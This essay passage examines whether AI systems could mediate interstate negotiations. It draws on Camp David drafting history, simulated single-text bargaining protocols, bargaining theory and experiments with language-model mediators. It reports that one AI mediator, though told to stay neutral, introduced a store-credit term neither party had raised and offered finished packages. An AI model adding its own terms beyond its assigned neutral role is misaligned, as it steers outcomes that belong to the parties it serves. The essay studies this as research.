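The State Department's *Draft Summary of Meetings* and its footnotes track the text day by day. Harold Saunders, an assistant secretary of state, wrote the first draft of the overall framework on 9 September. The Israelis received a version on the afternoon of the 10th and argued over it with Carter until three the next morning. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, recorded on a master copy which Israeli changes the Americans accepted. Later that morning Carter took Sadat through a new version, revised in light of the Israeli comments. The Egyptian foreign minister complained that evening that it retreated from earlier American positions, and his delegation handed over written comments on the 12th.

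Egypt first saw the text after Israel had influenced it. An AI mediator could at least send both governments the same draft at the same time.

Carter wrote the first draft of the separate agreement on Sinai, the Egyptian territory Israel had occupied since 1967, on a yellow pad in about half an hour. The manuscript, which the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces in *Camp David Negotiations* (1978), allowed Egypt no more than one division within about 50 kilometres east of the Suez Canal and gave Israel three to nine months to withdraw to a line in the middle of the peninsula. Sadat asked for two changes before the Israelis saw it. Quandt remembered "some twenty versions" before everyone agreed, and *Getting to Yes* puts the number at about 23.

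Saunders's *Draft Text Prepared by the Assistant Secretary of State* based the negotiations on all the principles of United Nations Security Council Resolution 242, "including the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war". Begin objected to that language at length. The signed preamble, in the United Nations' copy of the *Framework for Peace in the Middle East* (1978), refers instead to Resolution 242 "in all its parts". Because the resolution contains the disputed phrase, Sadat could say that the agreement still included it, while Begin could say that he had not signed it.

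Saunders had also included a freeze on Israeli settlements during the negotiations. The signed framework omitted it, and Carter and Begin later disagreed about whether Begin had promised a freeze anyway. Begin refused to cover Sinai and the West Bank in one document, so Carter persuaded Sadat to accept two, with no legal link between them.

Samuel Lewis, then the ambassador to Israel, thought passing papers back and forth was an excellent technique, but said that it was not overcoming the basic disagreement about the West Bank. So Carter asked each leader to name one senior person to a drafting group. Aharon Barak for Israel and Osama el-Baz for Egypt worked through the text with Carter and Vance for many hours, and then each had to persuade his own leader to accept the result. Lewis said that Begin accepted language from Barak that he would never have accepted directly from Carter or Sadat.

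This is the best evidence from Camp David for the idea that the terms have to be the parties' own. It is one official's recollection from fifteen years later, but it is quite specific. An AI mediator could copy the arrangement by leaving the wording to one drafter from each side and doing the clerical work itself.

Israeli settlements in Sinai were among the last obstacles to agreement at Camp David. Sadat insisted that Israel remove them, and Begin would not agree. Sadat eventually accepted wording that left the decision to a vote in the Israeli parliament. A formula that divides issues between two states would have had trouble producing that solution, because the solution changed who would decide.

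Camp David is much weaker evidence that a neutral procedure can succeed by itself, because the Americans had large interests of their own. Carter and his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, feared that a stalemate could lead to another war, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Two Weeks at Camp David*. Strieff's thesis, *President and Peacemaker*, is about the effect of American domestic politics on Carter's diplomacy.

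The planning was not especially neutral either. Three weeks before the summit, an official wrote in the State Department's *Paper Prepared in the Department of State* that American ideas "must seem to emerge from a genuine process of negotiation", and worried about having to drop "the fig leaf of negotiations". He considered a visible failure unacceptable because it would hurt Carter's prestige. He wanted an American statement of position that Sadat could just about accept, and he expected Israel to dislike it.

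The summit didn't follow that plan. Hermann Eilts, then the ambassador to Egypt, said the Egyptian delegation thought Sadat was conceding too much to Carter, and the Egyptian foreign minister resigned before the signing. But the plan shows that a mediator can use a single text to make its own preferences look like the product of the talks.

Carter called himself a "mediator and active negotiator" in a passage that the State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes. Quandt said Carter was not above making strong threats. American officials told the Israelis that the United States was ready to supply military equipment. When Sadat decided to leave on 15 September, Carter talked him into staying. An AI mediator would have had the drafts but none of this leverage, and nobody can say whether the drafts alone would have been enough to reach an agreement.

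### The procedure as an algorithm

Computer scientists have tested the single-text procedure in simulations, without a president as mediator. Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, simulated two parties negotiating a contract of 100 clauses, each of which could be included or left out, giving about 10³⁰ possible contracts. A clause's value to a party depended on which other clauses were included, as it often does in a treaty. For each simulation, the program assigned every pair of clauses a random value between −1 and 1 for each party, and a contract's utility to a party was the sum of the values of the pairs it contained.

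The mediator starts with a random contract, and each party votes to accept or reject it. After each vote, the mediator takes the last contract that both parties accepted, changes one clause at random, and puts the result to a new vote. The process runs for a fixed number of proposals. The mediator does not evaluate the terms, so its role is almost entirely procedural.

Some of the simulated parties, called hill-climbers, accept a change only if it makes them better off. Others, called annealers, will accept some losses early on. An annealer accepts a contract that is worse for it by ΔU with probability

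e^(−ΔU/T)

where T is a "temperature" that falls during the negotiation. At first T is high and the annealer accepts almost anything. By the end it behaves like a hill-climber.

The example shows why anyone would accept a loss. Suppose each issue must go entirely to A or B, and the first draft gives missile ceilings to B and the other two issues to A, for utilities of 40 for A and 30 for B. Both (60, 70) and (85, 40) would be better for both sides. But the mediator changes only one issue at a time. Moving missile ceilings to A would leave B with 0, moving inspections to B would leave A with 15, and moving sanctions relief to B would leave A with 25. One side loses from each change and votes against it, so two hill-climbers stay at (40, 30).

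Suppose A lets B have sanctions relief, which gives (25, 70), and hopes to get missile ceilings next. If B is willing to lose something too, they reach (85, 40), and both have gained overall. If B accepts only changes that improve its own score, it votes against the ceilings and keeps its 70, and A stays at 25.

Klein and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. In this table, each pair of numbers shows how good the final contract was for party 1 and for party 2, where a score of 1 means the best possible contract for that party.

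| | Party 2 accepts only improvements | Party 2 accepts early losses |
|---|---|---|
| **Party 1 accepts only improvements** | 0.73, 0.74 | 0.99, 0.51 |
| **Party 1 accepts early losses** | 0.51, 0.99 | 0.84, 0.84 |

If party 2 is stubborn and accepts only improvements, party 1 gets 0.73 by also being stubborn and 0.51 by being flexible. If party 2 is flexible, party 1 gets 0.99 by being stubborn and 0.84 by being flexible. Party 1 therefore does better by being stubborn whatever party 2 does, and the same is true for party 2. So both are stubborn and get about 0.73, when they could have had 0.84 by both being flexible. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

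A party could start out flexible and turn stubborn if the other side never gives way, but this helps only a little. It takes several hundred proposals to tell a stubborn party from a flexible one, and by the hundredth the parties have already settled 40 to 60% of the final joint value.

The procedure worked when the mediator was flexible instead of the parties. In the revised version, the mediator sometimes keeps working on a contract that one or both parties rejected, but does so less often as time goes on. The parties also mark each vote as strong or weak, and a strong yes outweighs a weak no. With these changes, joint utility reached about 99% of the maximum.

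But then a party gains by exaggerating. One that marked every vote as strong got 0.93 against an honest opponent, who got only 0.66. Klein and colleagues stopped this by capping how many more times the mediator could override one party's objections than the other's. With a cap of three, an exaggerator got 0.78 against an honest party's 0.81, and honesty became the better choice whatever the other side did.

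The result is encouraging for procedural mediation because a rule about process removed the reason to lie without anyone handing over a utility function. But Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003) acknowledge in *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts* that a mediator allowed to overrule votes could overrule one side's more often. They also tested a version with no mediator, in which the parties take turns proposing changes, roll dice that both can see, and pay each other in tokens for overrides. This version also reached 99%, with about 200 exchanges instead of 2,500 proposals.

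Voting also creates a privacy problem, because an observer can infer what each side wants from a long record of votes. A protocol in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) also changes one clause at a time, but runs the search under secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets several computers calculate a result together without revealing their inputs to one another.

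All of this happened between programs with random preferences. The 99% is also a share of the two parties' combined utility, so it depends on the same doubtful comparison of points as the egalitarian solution.

### Language models told to be neutral

A language model can read both sides' criticism and suggest two changes together instead of changing clauses at random. These changes would take A and B from (40, 30) to (85, 40) in one step. But a mediator that chooses which changes to combine is doing more than keeping the draft and counting votes.

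James Hale and Jonathan Gratch encountered this problem in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. They recruited 164 people to play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer, played by the language model GPT-4o, claimed to have received the wrong one. The two sides had to settle a refund, the negative reviews each had posted about the other, and apologies. Each seller divided 100 points among these issues. An AI mediated 55 of the disputes and novices from a crowdsourcing site mediated 50, while 59 had no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see the two sides' points.

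The AI mediator had instructions to be neutral and to guide the parties to a "voluntary agreement". It suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities to speak, far more often than the human mediators, whose suggestions also tended to be vaguer. One human mediator said that a deal would require both sides to compromise. In one message, the AI offered a choice of two packages, the first including a 20% store credit. Store credit was not one of the issues in the dispute, so unless a disputant had already brought it up, the AI had added a term of its own.

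Suggesting a trade stays close to procedure if both parties have already said they care about the things to be traded. But offering two finished packages is formulation, even when phrased as a question. Kovach and Love would object to both. Hale and Gratch themselves suggest that language models may naturally be evaluative mediators.

The model in the experiment wasn't told to keep to procedure, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can't. Its instructions listed unreasonable demands as a reason to step in, and a mediator can't call a demand unreasonable without judging its substance. They also encouraged agreements that were good for both sides. Two governments that wanted a stricter mediator could let it combine only wording the delegations had submitted, though it would still choose what to combine.

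They might also ask how much they would lose by holding the mediator to procedure. Someone walked away from 47% of the disputes with the AI mediator, compared with 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one, but differences of that size could easily be chance. When there was more room for trades, the AI seemed to help the parties find more joint value than human mediators did, though that result fell just short of statistical significance. The clearest effect was on mood, and a mediator can calm people down without proposing anything. Sellers expressed less anger, fear and sadness just after the AI spoke than just before, while the human mediators made no significant difference.

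Mediating between diplomats is harder than mediating between people role-playing a dispute over a jersey. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 40 scenarios based on real disputes in eight fields, including international ones. Language models played the disputants, and the researchers kept only scenarios that ended in deadlock in all three runs without a mediator. Unlike Hale and Gratch's mediators, the mediators in this test could not see anyone's preferences and had to infer them from the conversation, as a mediator between secretive governments would.

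The main measure was how much of the remaining disagreement the mediator removed. If the parties got 40% of the way to full agreement alone and 60% with a mediator, the mediator closed a third of the gap. The best of the eight models, GPT-5.4-mini, closed 34.4% on average. The eight models averaged 25.9% overall and 22.2% in the international disputes. Speaking up quickly didn't help much, as the two models that responded fastest when agreement slipped were among the weakest overall.

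These figures probably understate what AI mediators can do now. The researchers did not test the larger GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as mediators, although they used both elsewhere in the study, and models have improved since. The pattern of failures is more worrying for mediation between rivals. Every model scored 19 to 64 percentage points lower when the disputants were competitive, and every model also did worse when both sides were easily provoked. Scores also fell as the disputants' cultural profiles moved further from American norms.

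Yun and colleagues measured agreement and left procedural fairness for later work, so a mediator that talked the weaker party into conceding every point would have scored very well.

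## Whether a neutral procedure leaves the outcome open

Supporters of procedural mediation argue that an even-handed process leaves the terms to the parties. We can test this with the missile example, because we know both sides' points and can work out where each procedure leads. Some procedures fix the terms almost as tightly as a formula does. Others leave the terms open, but then the mediator may end up choosing them.

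### One opening draft, many endings

Suppose a mediator working from a single negotiating text starts with a draft that splits every issue in half, worth 50 points to each government, and makes only changes that both prefer. Neither government can then finish below 50. This excludes the two ends of the frontier but still allows any point on it between (76.7, 50) and (50, 75). The outcome depends on which revisions the mediator tries.

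The mediator we followed earlier met A's first complaint, about missile ceilings, only halfway. That produced a draft worth 57.5 to A and 62.5 to B, and the final settlement was worth 62.5 to A and 67 to B. The mediator could just as easily have given A all of missile ceilings and B all of sanctions relief at once. That draft would be worth 72.5 to A and 55 to B, so both would prefer it to the even split. It is also efficient, so the mediator would have stopped there. The opening draft and the complaints are the same in both cases, yet A ends up ten points better off and B twelve points worse off in the second.

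A mediator biased toward one side could go further. It could give A all of missile ceilings and 65% of the inspection issue, and B all of sanctions relief, which scores 76.25 for A and 50.5 for B. Or it could give B all of sanctions relief and inspections, and A 84% of missile ceilings, which scores 50.4 for A and 74.8 for B. Both governments would prefer either draft to the even split, so neither could say the mediator had made it concede anything.

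The early revisions matter most. Before the first one, A could have finished anywhere between 50 and 76.7. After the mediator proposed (57.5, 62.5), A could finish only between 57.5 and 66.25. The first revision therefore removed two-thirds of the range, while the delegations probably still thought of the text as a rough draft.

### Where the first draft comes from

Howard Raiffa suspected that the opening draft in a single-text negotiation strongly affects the final agreement. Korhonen, Oretskin and colleagues (1995), in *The Impact of a Biased Starting Position*, tested this on business students in Helsinki and New Mexico.

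In Helsinki, 20 pairs of students bargained over wages, holidays, job security and fringe benefits, with one student representing labour and the other management. Each pair received four proposals in turn, each better for both sides than the one before, and the last was efficient. In the neutral series, the last proposal was worth 103 points to each side. In a series that favoured labour throughout, it was worth 124 to labour and 64 to management. The students could accept the last proposal or keep bargaining on their own.

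Of the eight pairs that received a consistently biased series of proposals, seven reached a deal that favoured the same side as the first draft, though less strongly, and one reached a deal that favoured the other side. When later proposals corrected the first draft's bias, the researchers found no lasting effect from it.

The New Mexico students negotiated the terms of a temporary job in Europe, using their own preferences instead of assigned points. Of the 15 pairs given a biased series of proposals, 14 reached a deal biased in the same direction. In these pairs, 21 of the 30 students correctly identified which side the last proposal favoured. But 10 of the 12 students who received neutral proposals also thought they saw a bias, so suspicion was weak evidence of actual bias.

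Korhonen and colleagues suggest that negotiators hesitate to depart far from a mediator's text because the mediator has some authority. They add that once a draft is efficient, any further change makes one side worse off, and that side will resist it. The second explanation applies to diplomats as much as to students. However, the experiments used large, deliberate biases, and a foreign ministry would study a first draft much more closely than a student working for extra credit would.

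Pairs that departed from the mediator's text also often missed better deals. In Helsinki, 13 pairs settled on something other than the last proposal, and nine of them passed up a deal that would have been better for both sides.

Korhonen and colleagues compare ten methods for writing a mediator's first draft, some of them Raiffa's, and consider all ten neutral. In one method, the parties take turns, each settling an issue of its choice in its own favour. If A goes first in the missile example, A takes missile ceilings, B takes sanctions relief, and A takes inspections, which gives A 85 points and B 40. If B goes first, B takes sanctions relief, A takes missile ceilings, and B takes inspections, which gives A 60 points and B 70. Both drafts are efficient, so no revision could improve either one for both sides. The order of turns alone would change A's result by 25 points.

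Another method is to toss a coin for each issue and let the winner choose the terms. This produces one of the eight packages in the original table, four of which are efficient, so half the time the mediator would have nothing to revise. In half of those cases, one state would have won everything and the other would walk out.

Korhonen and colleagues prefer opening drafts that are bad for both sides, because they leave more room for joint improvement. But a worse draft also leaves more of the outcome to the mediator's discretion, because less of it is settled in advance. One of the ten methods starts from a draft worth no more to either side than failed talks. From there, revisions that both sides prefer could lead to any efficient deal the two states could accept, from (96.25, 10) to (20, 90).

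### Taking turns to draft

The governments can take this choice away from the mediator by writing the texts themselves. In alternating drafts, the parties take turns proposing a full text, which the other side accepts or answers with its own. The mediator only passes the drafts between them, so it has no revisions to choose. The outcome might then seem to depend only on how well each side negotiates.

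In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein proved that, under certain conditions, two rational parties who alternate offers have only one reasonable outcome, and that they reach it with the first offer. Before then, economists believed roughly that the procedure left the outcome open. According to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), they tended to agree that the result of a bargain depended on a vague "bargaining ability".

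In Rubinstein's version, the parties want to settle because they lose by waiting. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, also analysed a version in which the talks might collapse. This version seems closer to diplomacy, where a border clash or a change of government can suddenly end negotiations.

Suppose that after each refusal there is a probability p that the talks collapse, leaving A with 20 and B with 10. Write x₁ and y₁ for the gains over failure that A's draft gives to A and B, and x₂ and y₂ for the gains that B's draft gives them. When B receives A's draft, it can accept and gain y₁. If it refuses, the talks survive with probability 1 − p and B then proposes its own draft, which gives it y₂. A wants to concede as little as possible, so it offers exactly enough to make refusal pointless:

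y₁ = (1 − p) × y₂

B makes the same calculation when it writes a draft for A:

x₂ = (1 − p) × x₁

In the example, both drafts give A its way on missile ceilings and B its way on sanctions relief. If B's share of the inspection issue is s₁ in A's draft and s₂ in B's, the equations become

30 + 30s₁ = (1 − p)(30 + 30s₂)

65 − 25s₂ = (1 − p)(65 − 25s₁)

| Risk of collapse after a refusal | B's share if A drafts first | B's share if B drafts first |
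|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.5%, for utilities of (67.4, 61.2) | 89.5%, for utilities of (62.6, 66.8) |
| 1% | 79.1%, for utilities of (65.2, 63.7) | 80.9%, for utilities of (64.8, 64.3) |

With a 10% risk, A's draft gives B a gain of 51.2. If B refused, it would have a 90% chance of gaining 56.8 from its own draft, so its expected gain would also be 51.2. B therefore has no reason to refuse.

B might threaten to refuse anything below 90 points, the most it could hope for. Under the theory, such a threat counts only if B would actually carry it out. Suppose B could get 90 points, a gain of 80, whenever it drafted. A would then have to offer B a gain of 72 in its own draft, which would still leave A a gain of 16. But if A can gain 16 by drafting, it will refuse any draft from B that gives it less than 90% of that, or 14.4. Conceding 14.4 to A leaves B a gain of at most 72.8, so 80 was too high.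 Repeating the argument lowers B's maximum gain to 67.0, then to 62.2, and eventually to 56.8. The lowest gain B could fear rises to the same number, so only one outcome is possible.

### Why the two drafts meet at the Nash solution

The two equations also imply that both drafts always have the same product of gains. In A's draft, the product is x₁ × y₁. By the first equation, this equals (1 − p) × x₁ × y₂, and by the second, that equals x₂ × y₂, the product in the other draft. With a 10% risk, both products are 2,423.

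Along the frontier, this product rises to a single peak and then falls. The peak is the Nash solution, where B gets 80% of the inspection issue and the product is 2,430. Two different drafts with equal products must lie on opposite sides of the peak. As the risk of collapse falls, each delegation risks less by refusing, so the drafts move closer together and converge on the peak between them. The delegations would therefore agree on the Nash solution without ever calculating a product.

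Nash had hoped for results like this. In 1953 he wrote that the approach through axioms and the approach through a game of offers each helped to justify the other. Economists now call the work of matching formulas with procedures the Nash programme. Binmore and colleagues describe its ultimate aim as classifying the settings in which people negotiate and finding a suitable solution for each.

In Nash's own procedure, each side submits a sealed demand for the utility it wants. If an agreement can meet both demands, both sides get what they asked for, and otherwise the talks fail. Almost any efficient deal could result. If A expects B to demand 70, A can do no better than demand 60, and if B expects A to demand 60, B can do no better than demand 70. The same reasoning supports a deal in which A demands 85 and B demands 40. This is about as open as a neutral procedure can be, but the outcome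 depends on which deal each government happens to expect. Nash then supposed that both sides were slightly unsure which agreements were possible. This made greedy demands risky, and the demands approached his solution.

Another model, which John Harsanyi developed from earlier work by Frederik Zeuthen, starts with two incompatible demands and is used to work out which side should back down. Suppose A insists on (85, 40) and B on (60, 70). Compared with accepting B's deal, holding out gains A 25 points if B backs down and loses it 40 if neither does. Compared with accepting A's deal, B could gain 30 or lose 30 by holding out. A would risk a larger loss for a smaller gain, so A backs down and they settle on (60, 70), which has the higher product of gains.

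Binmore and colleagues say their theory has only "peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement is or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute. Their results are predictions about skilled and selfish negotiators. A supporter of computed settlements could use these results to argue that the Nash formula only saves governments the trouble of bargaining, but the results don't show that the Nash solution is fair.

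### What the result depends on

The theory assumes that each government knows what every possible draft is worth to the other, since otherwise A couldn't work out the least that B would accept. It also assumes that both can follow a long chain of reasoning about drafts nobody will ever write, and that each trusts the other to do the same. Real delegations don't behave this way. The theory predicts agreement on the first draft, but the Sinai agreement at Camp David went through about twenty.

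The terms must also be finely divisible. In an example from Binmore and colleagues, the parties can split a dollar only into whole cents, and any split can be the outcome if waiting a round costs less than a cent. Suppose A and B have settled everything except the number of inspection visits a year, from 0 to 20, and the risk of collapse is 1%. Each visit is worth 1.5 points to B and 1.25 to A, but either side loses at most about 0.65 points by refusing a draft. A side that expects to get its number next time would rather refuse than give up a single visit, so every number from 0 to 20 can be an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues think the problem is usually unimportant, but treaties contain many small whole numbers.

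Both sides must also be equally worried about failure or delay. In Rubinstein's version, where the harm comes from delay, the more patient side gets more. As the time between drafts shrinks, the outcome approaches a weighted Nash solution, in which a party that discounts the future twice as fast as the other has half the weight. Suppose each state receives its failure payoff while the talks go on. If A is twice as impatient as B, B gets the whole inspection issue, and the payoffs are (60, 70). If B is twice as impatient as A, B gets only 20% of it, and the payoffs are (80, 46). A government that faces an election next spring would do badly against one that doesn't hold elections, even if the mediator passed every draft along faithfully. If A merely believed the risk of collapse was twice as high as B believed it was, the effect would be the same as if A were twice as impatient.

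The effect can be even more extreme when each round costs each side a fixed amount, such as a monthly loss from sanctions. If two parties are dividing a fixed sum and the side with lower costs drafts first, that side gets everything, even if the difference in costs is tiny. If the side with higher costs drafts first, it keeps only an amount equal to its rival's cost for one round.

Alternating drafts also treat a state's alternatives differently than a formula usually does. Suppose that if the talks collapse, a naval clash leaves A with 20 and B with 10, but A could instead leave calmly and sign a pact worth 50 with a third country. As long as A expects 65 from the talks, the pact changes nothing, because a threat to leave for 50 is not credible. Binmore and colleagues state the general principle that a party's outside option matters only if it is worth more than the party would get by bargaining.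 If the pact were worth 70, A would get exactly 70 and B would get 58.

A computing broker that used the 50-point pact as A's disagreement point would give A 80 points. Binmore and colleagues note that economists who model wage talks commonly make this choice. Whoever defines "failure" could therefore move the computed settlement by 15 points. Alternating drafts have the advantage that nobody has to define it for both sides.

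With three parties, the theory no longer predicts a single outcome. The economist Avner Shaked found that when three players take turns proposing how to divide a cake and don't lose too much by waiting, any division can be an equilibrium. So alternating drafts would be a poor guide to a settlement among the six claimants to the Spratly Islands.

### Would a coin toss make the order fair?

With a 10% risk of collapse, drafting first is worth almost five points to A and almost six to B. Tossing a coin for the first draft, the obvious remedy, removes this advantage only on average. Before the toss, B's expected share of the inspection issue is 80%, exactly the Nash share, but the one treaty the governments sign gives B either 70.5% or 89.5%. A minister may find it hard to defend the lower figure on the grounds that the coin was fair.

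Tossing a coin before every draft makes the difference larger. B would get 62% of the issue if A won the first toss and 98% if B won it. When turns alternate, a side that refuses a draft knows it will write the next one. With a new toss each time, its rival might write the next one too, so refusing is worth less and the winner of the toss can demand more.

A better remedy is to make each refusal less dangerous. Binmore and colleagues point out that the advantage of going first disappears as the time between offers shrinks. If talks collapse because of outside events, an AI mediator should be able to lower the risk per round by delivering drafts in minutes instead of weeks. But if refusals themselves cause the collapse, because each one humiliates a leader or gives a hostile press more material, speed won't help and might make things worse. Neither faster drafts nor a coin toss to decide who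 goes first corrects for unequal patience.

### Procedures that lead to other formulas

Other procedures lead to other formulas. In 1984 the economist Hervé Moulin designed a procedure that leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, under which each side gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for.

Each government submits a probability as a sealed bid. The higher bidder proposes a deal, and if the other side accepts, they sign it. If the other side refuses, it makes a counterproposal. If the higher bidder refuses the counterproposal, the talks fail. If the higher bidder accepts, a referee holds a lottery in which the counterproposal takes effect with a probability equal to the winning bid, and otherwise the talks fail.

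Suppose A wins with a bid of 63%. B could refuse A's proposal and counter with the deal it likes best, which gives B a gain of 80 and leaves A barely willing to accept. The lottery gives that deal a 63% chance, so refusing is worth about 50.4 to B. A must therefore offer B a gain of 50.4, which leaves A a gain of 48.0, and this split is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

If A had bid more, it would have had to offer B more. If A had bid less while B bid 63%, B would have won and offered A 63% of A's largest possible gain, which is again 48.0. So neither side can improve on a bid of 63%.

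Binmore and colleagues doubt that an auction for "fractions of a dictatorship" counts as bargaining in the ordinary sense. A more practical problem between states is that, after an unlucky lottery, both governments would still prefer the deal they had just lost, and no mediator could stop them from signing it. If both expected that, neither would fear the lottery, and the procedure would no longer lead to the settlement the formula gives.

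Raiffa proposed another solution in the early 1950s, which reaches the frontier by taking midpoints. In the example, it starts from the payoffs if talks fail, (20, 10). From there A could get at most 96.25 and B at most 90. If a coin toss decided which of them got its best deal, their average payoffs would be (58.1, 50), which becomes the new starting point. A could now get at most 76.7 and B at most 70.9 without making the other worse off, so the next midpoint is (67.4, 60.5). A third step reaches the frontier at (67.7, 60.8), where B gets about 69% of the inspection issue.

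A simple procedure reaches the same settlement. Suppose a coin toss decides who writes each draft, refusing a draft doesn't risk ending the talks, and the talks end at a fixed deadline. In the last round, whoever wins the toss can demand its best deal, because the other side has no time to make a counteroffer. Both sides can therefore expect (58.1, 50) if they reach that round, and neither will accept less in the round before. Each earlier round adds another of Raiffa's steps. With four or more rounds, the result is the same whoever wins the first toss.

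A mediator that sets a firm deadline leads A and B towards a 69% share for B, while one that lets the talks run on at a small risk of collapse leads them towards 80%. If the sides took fixed turns before the deadline instead of tossing a coin, the side with the last turn could refuse everything until then and take almost all the gains. The choice of timetable would matter more to B than most of the arguments its delegation could make about inspections, although diplomats tend to treat timetables as an administrative matter.

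### What a mediator can't learn from directions

In all these procedures the governments do the calculating. No mediator can find the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution on its own in every dispute if it learns only each party's preferred direction of change, which is the kind of comment delegations already make about a draft. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, which proposed the algorithm that works from those directions, contains the proof.

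One issue is enough for the proof. Suppose two parties must choose a number x between 0 and 1. The first wants 0 and the second wants 1. The first party's loss is x², the second's is (1 − x)², and each loses 1 if the talks fail. The parties' positions are symmetric, so both formulas give x = 0.5.

Now suppose that the first party's loss is x⁴ instead. It ranks every outcome as before, but moderate concessions hurt it less. The Nash solution moves to about 0.60 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to about 0.62. At every draft, the first party still says "lower" and the second says "higher". The mediator gets the same answers in both disputes, so it must propose the same number, which will be wrong in at least one of them.

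More rounds of comments won't help, because a direction never shows how strongly a side feels.

If a mediator gives both directions equal weight, they cancel exactly on a single issue, so the draft stays wherever it started. This is the simplest case of the single text's starting-draft problem. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* finds the same fault in two earlier methods that search for changes both parties would welcome.

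The proposed alternative weights each party's direction by how far the current draft is from that party's favourite outcome. At x = 0.2, the first party is 0.2 from its favourite and the second is 0.8 away, so the draft moves up. It settles at 0.5 from any starting point, whether the first party's loss is x² or x⁴. In a simulation with ten agents choosing positions on a plane, the researchers exaggerated half the agents' costs without changing how those agents ranked the outcomes. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions shifted in favour of those agents, but the new method's solution did not.

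Rival governments could still manipulate the method by lying about their favourite outcome. If the second party said it wanted 2, the draft would settle at 1, the outcome it actually wanted. Agreeing on the limits of each issue beforehand would prevent this particular lie. The method also measures distance in the terms of the treaty, so somebody has to decide how large a difference in missiles equals a difference of ten inspections. Nash's conditions avoided comparing utilities, but this method requires a similar comparison between issues.

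### One calculation or many questions

A mediator can estimate each delegation's preferred direction without asking for it outright, by proposing small changes and asking whether the delegation prefers the new draft ("yes", "no" or "indifferent"). *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* tests this on simulated investors who share a fund, allowing between 1 and 10,000 questions per investor at each step. More questions brought the result closer to the one with exact directions, and funds with more stocks needed more questions. Even with far too few questions, the typical result was closer to that target than the starting point was.

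A real delegation could not answer thousands of questions about each draft. An AI system representing the delegation could, but the government would first have to give that system a detailed account of its preferences.

When issues depend on one another, the number of questions a mediator would need to ask grows quickly. With 100 yes-or-no issues, there are about 10³⁰ possible packages, too many to ask about one by one. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* reduces the search by splitting the issues into clusters. If six issues connect five clusters of about 20, the mediator can find the best terms for each cluster separately under each of the 64 ways of fixing those six. That takes about 335 million evaluations instead of 10³⁰. The method looks for the package with the highest total utility and allows a payment between the parties, so it doesn't determine how they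 share the gains.

A government could at least stop answering when it noticed which outcome the questions were leading toward, whereas a broker that computes the settlement asks for all the information at the start.

### Who learns what, and who decides

Before a computing broker can apply the Nash rule, both governments must tell it their preferences, although neither has to tell the other. When the rivals take turns proposing drafts instead, the mediator doesn't need to know anything, but the rivals must already understand each other's preferences and fears. With that knowledge they could calculate the Nash solution themselves, and without it the theory doesn't guarantee that taking turns will lead them there.

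Hostile states usually hide their fallback plans from each other, so the convergence on 80% is weak evidence about where their talks would end. It is much stronger evidence that the order of drafts, the deadline and how much each side loses by delay affect the terms, because those effects appear even when both sides have full information and make no mistakes.

With a single text, the governments reveal their interests to the mediator gradually, and the mediator decides which revisions to try. The governments could limit that discretion by publishing a rule for revisions, such as requiring each new draft to raise both sides' scores by the same number of points. Starting from the even split, the text would end at (64.5, 64.5), the same result as adjusted winner. But the mediator would need both sides' points to follow such a rule, which would make it a computing broker that works in stages.

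If A and B refuse to hand over their points, a mediator drafting a single text keeps its discretion over the terms. If the two sides alternate drafts instead, whoever writes the timetable gets that influence. The governments can at least negotiate a timetable openly before the talks begin, and each can work out roughly whom a deadline or a first turn would help. They can't do either for a mediator's twentieth revision, because it depends on nineteen sets of comments that nobody has made yet.

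## What each side could verify

Suppose an AI mediator sends state A's foreign ministry a draft treaty worth 65 points to A and 64 to state B. If the mediator computed the settlement from figures each state submitted, A's officials will want to know whether it applied the agreed rule, whether B's figures were true, whether B changed them after learning A's, and who else has seen A's figures. If the draft came out of a procedure, they will want to know whether B got more time, different instructions or better treatment in private.

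Only some of these questions have exact answers. How much each side could verify depends largely on what the two governments are willing to show each other.

### Repeating the calculation

Anyone who has the rule and both sides' figures can repeat the calculation. A spreadsheet is enough for three issues. Each ministry could write its own program and compare the answers, which should match exactly.

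A's officials can also swap the labels, entering B's figures under A's name and A's under B's. An even-handed program must then swap the results too, so the figures that produced 65 points still produce 65. If a programmer had secretly given the state listed first on the form a weight of 0.6, A's figures would produce 74 points when listed first and 60 when listed second. A single swap would reveal the bias.

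A program can fail the same test even if nobody meant to bias it. Suppose two packages have the same product of gains, but one is better for A and the other is better for B. A program that keeps the first one it finds may always favour the state listed first on the form. The governments could agree to break ties with a public coin toss.

Swapping the states' labels won't reveal that a rule favours states with a certain trait. The Nash rule, for example, passes this test even though it gives a cautious state less, whatever that state is called.

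The bigger problem is that B will not show A its figures, because A would learn from them what B is prepared to concede and that B gets only 10 points if the talks fail. A can run the program on invented figures as often as it likes, but that doesn't show what happened to B's real ones.

A service like Mediator.ai, which infers utilities from a language model's comparisons of drafts, can also produce different figures from one run to the next, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose B's value for inspections comes out at 27 points in one run and 33 in another, with its other figures unchanged. The Nash rule would give B 74% of the inspection issue in the first case and 85% in the second. A couldn't tell whether someone had deliberately changed the estimate or it had changed by chance. The governments could fix the model version and the random numbers,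 though small differences between chips can still change the output. Averaging many runs and publishing the spread would probably work better.

### Locking in the figures

A digital commitment works like a sealed envelope, stopping B from changing its figures after learning A's. B first publishes a scrambled form of its figures that reveals nothing about them. When B later opens the commitment, it can reveal only the original figures.

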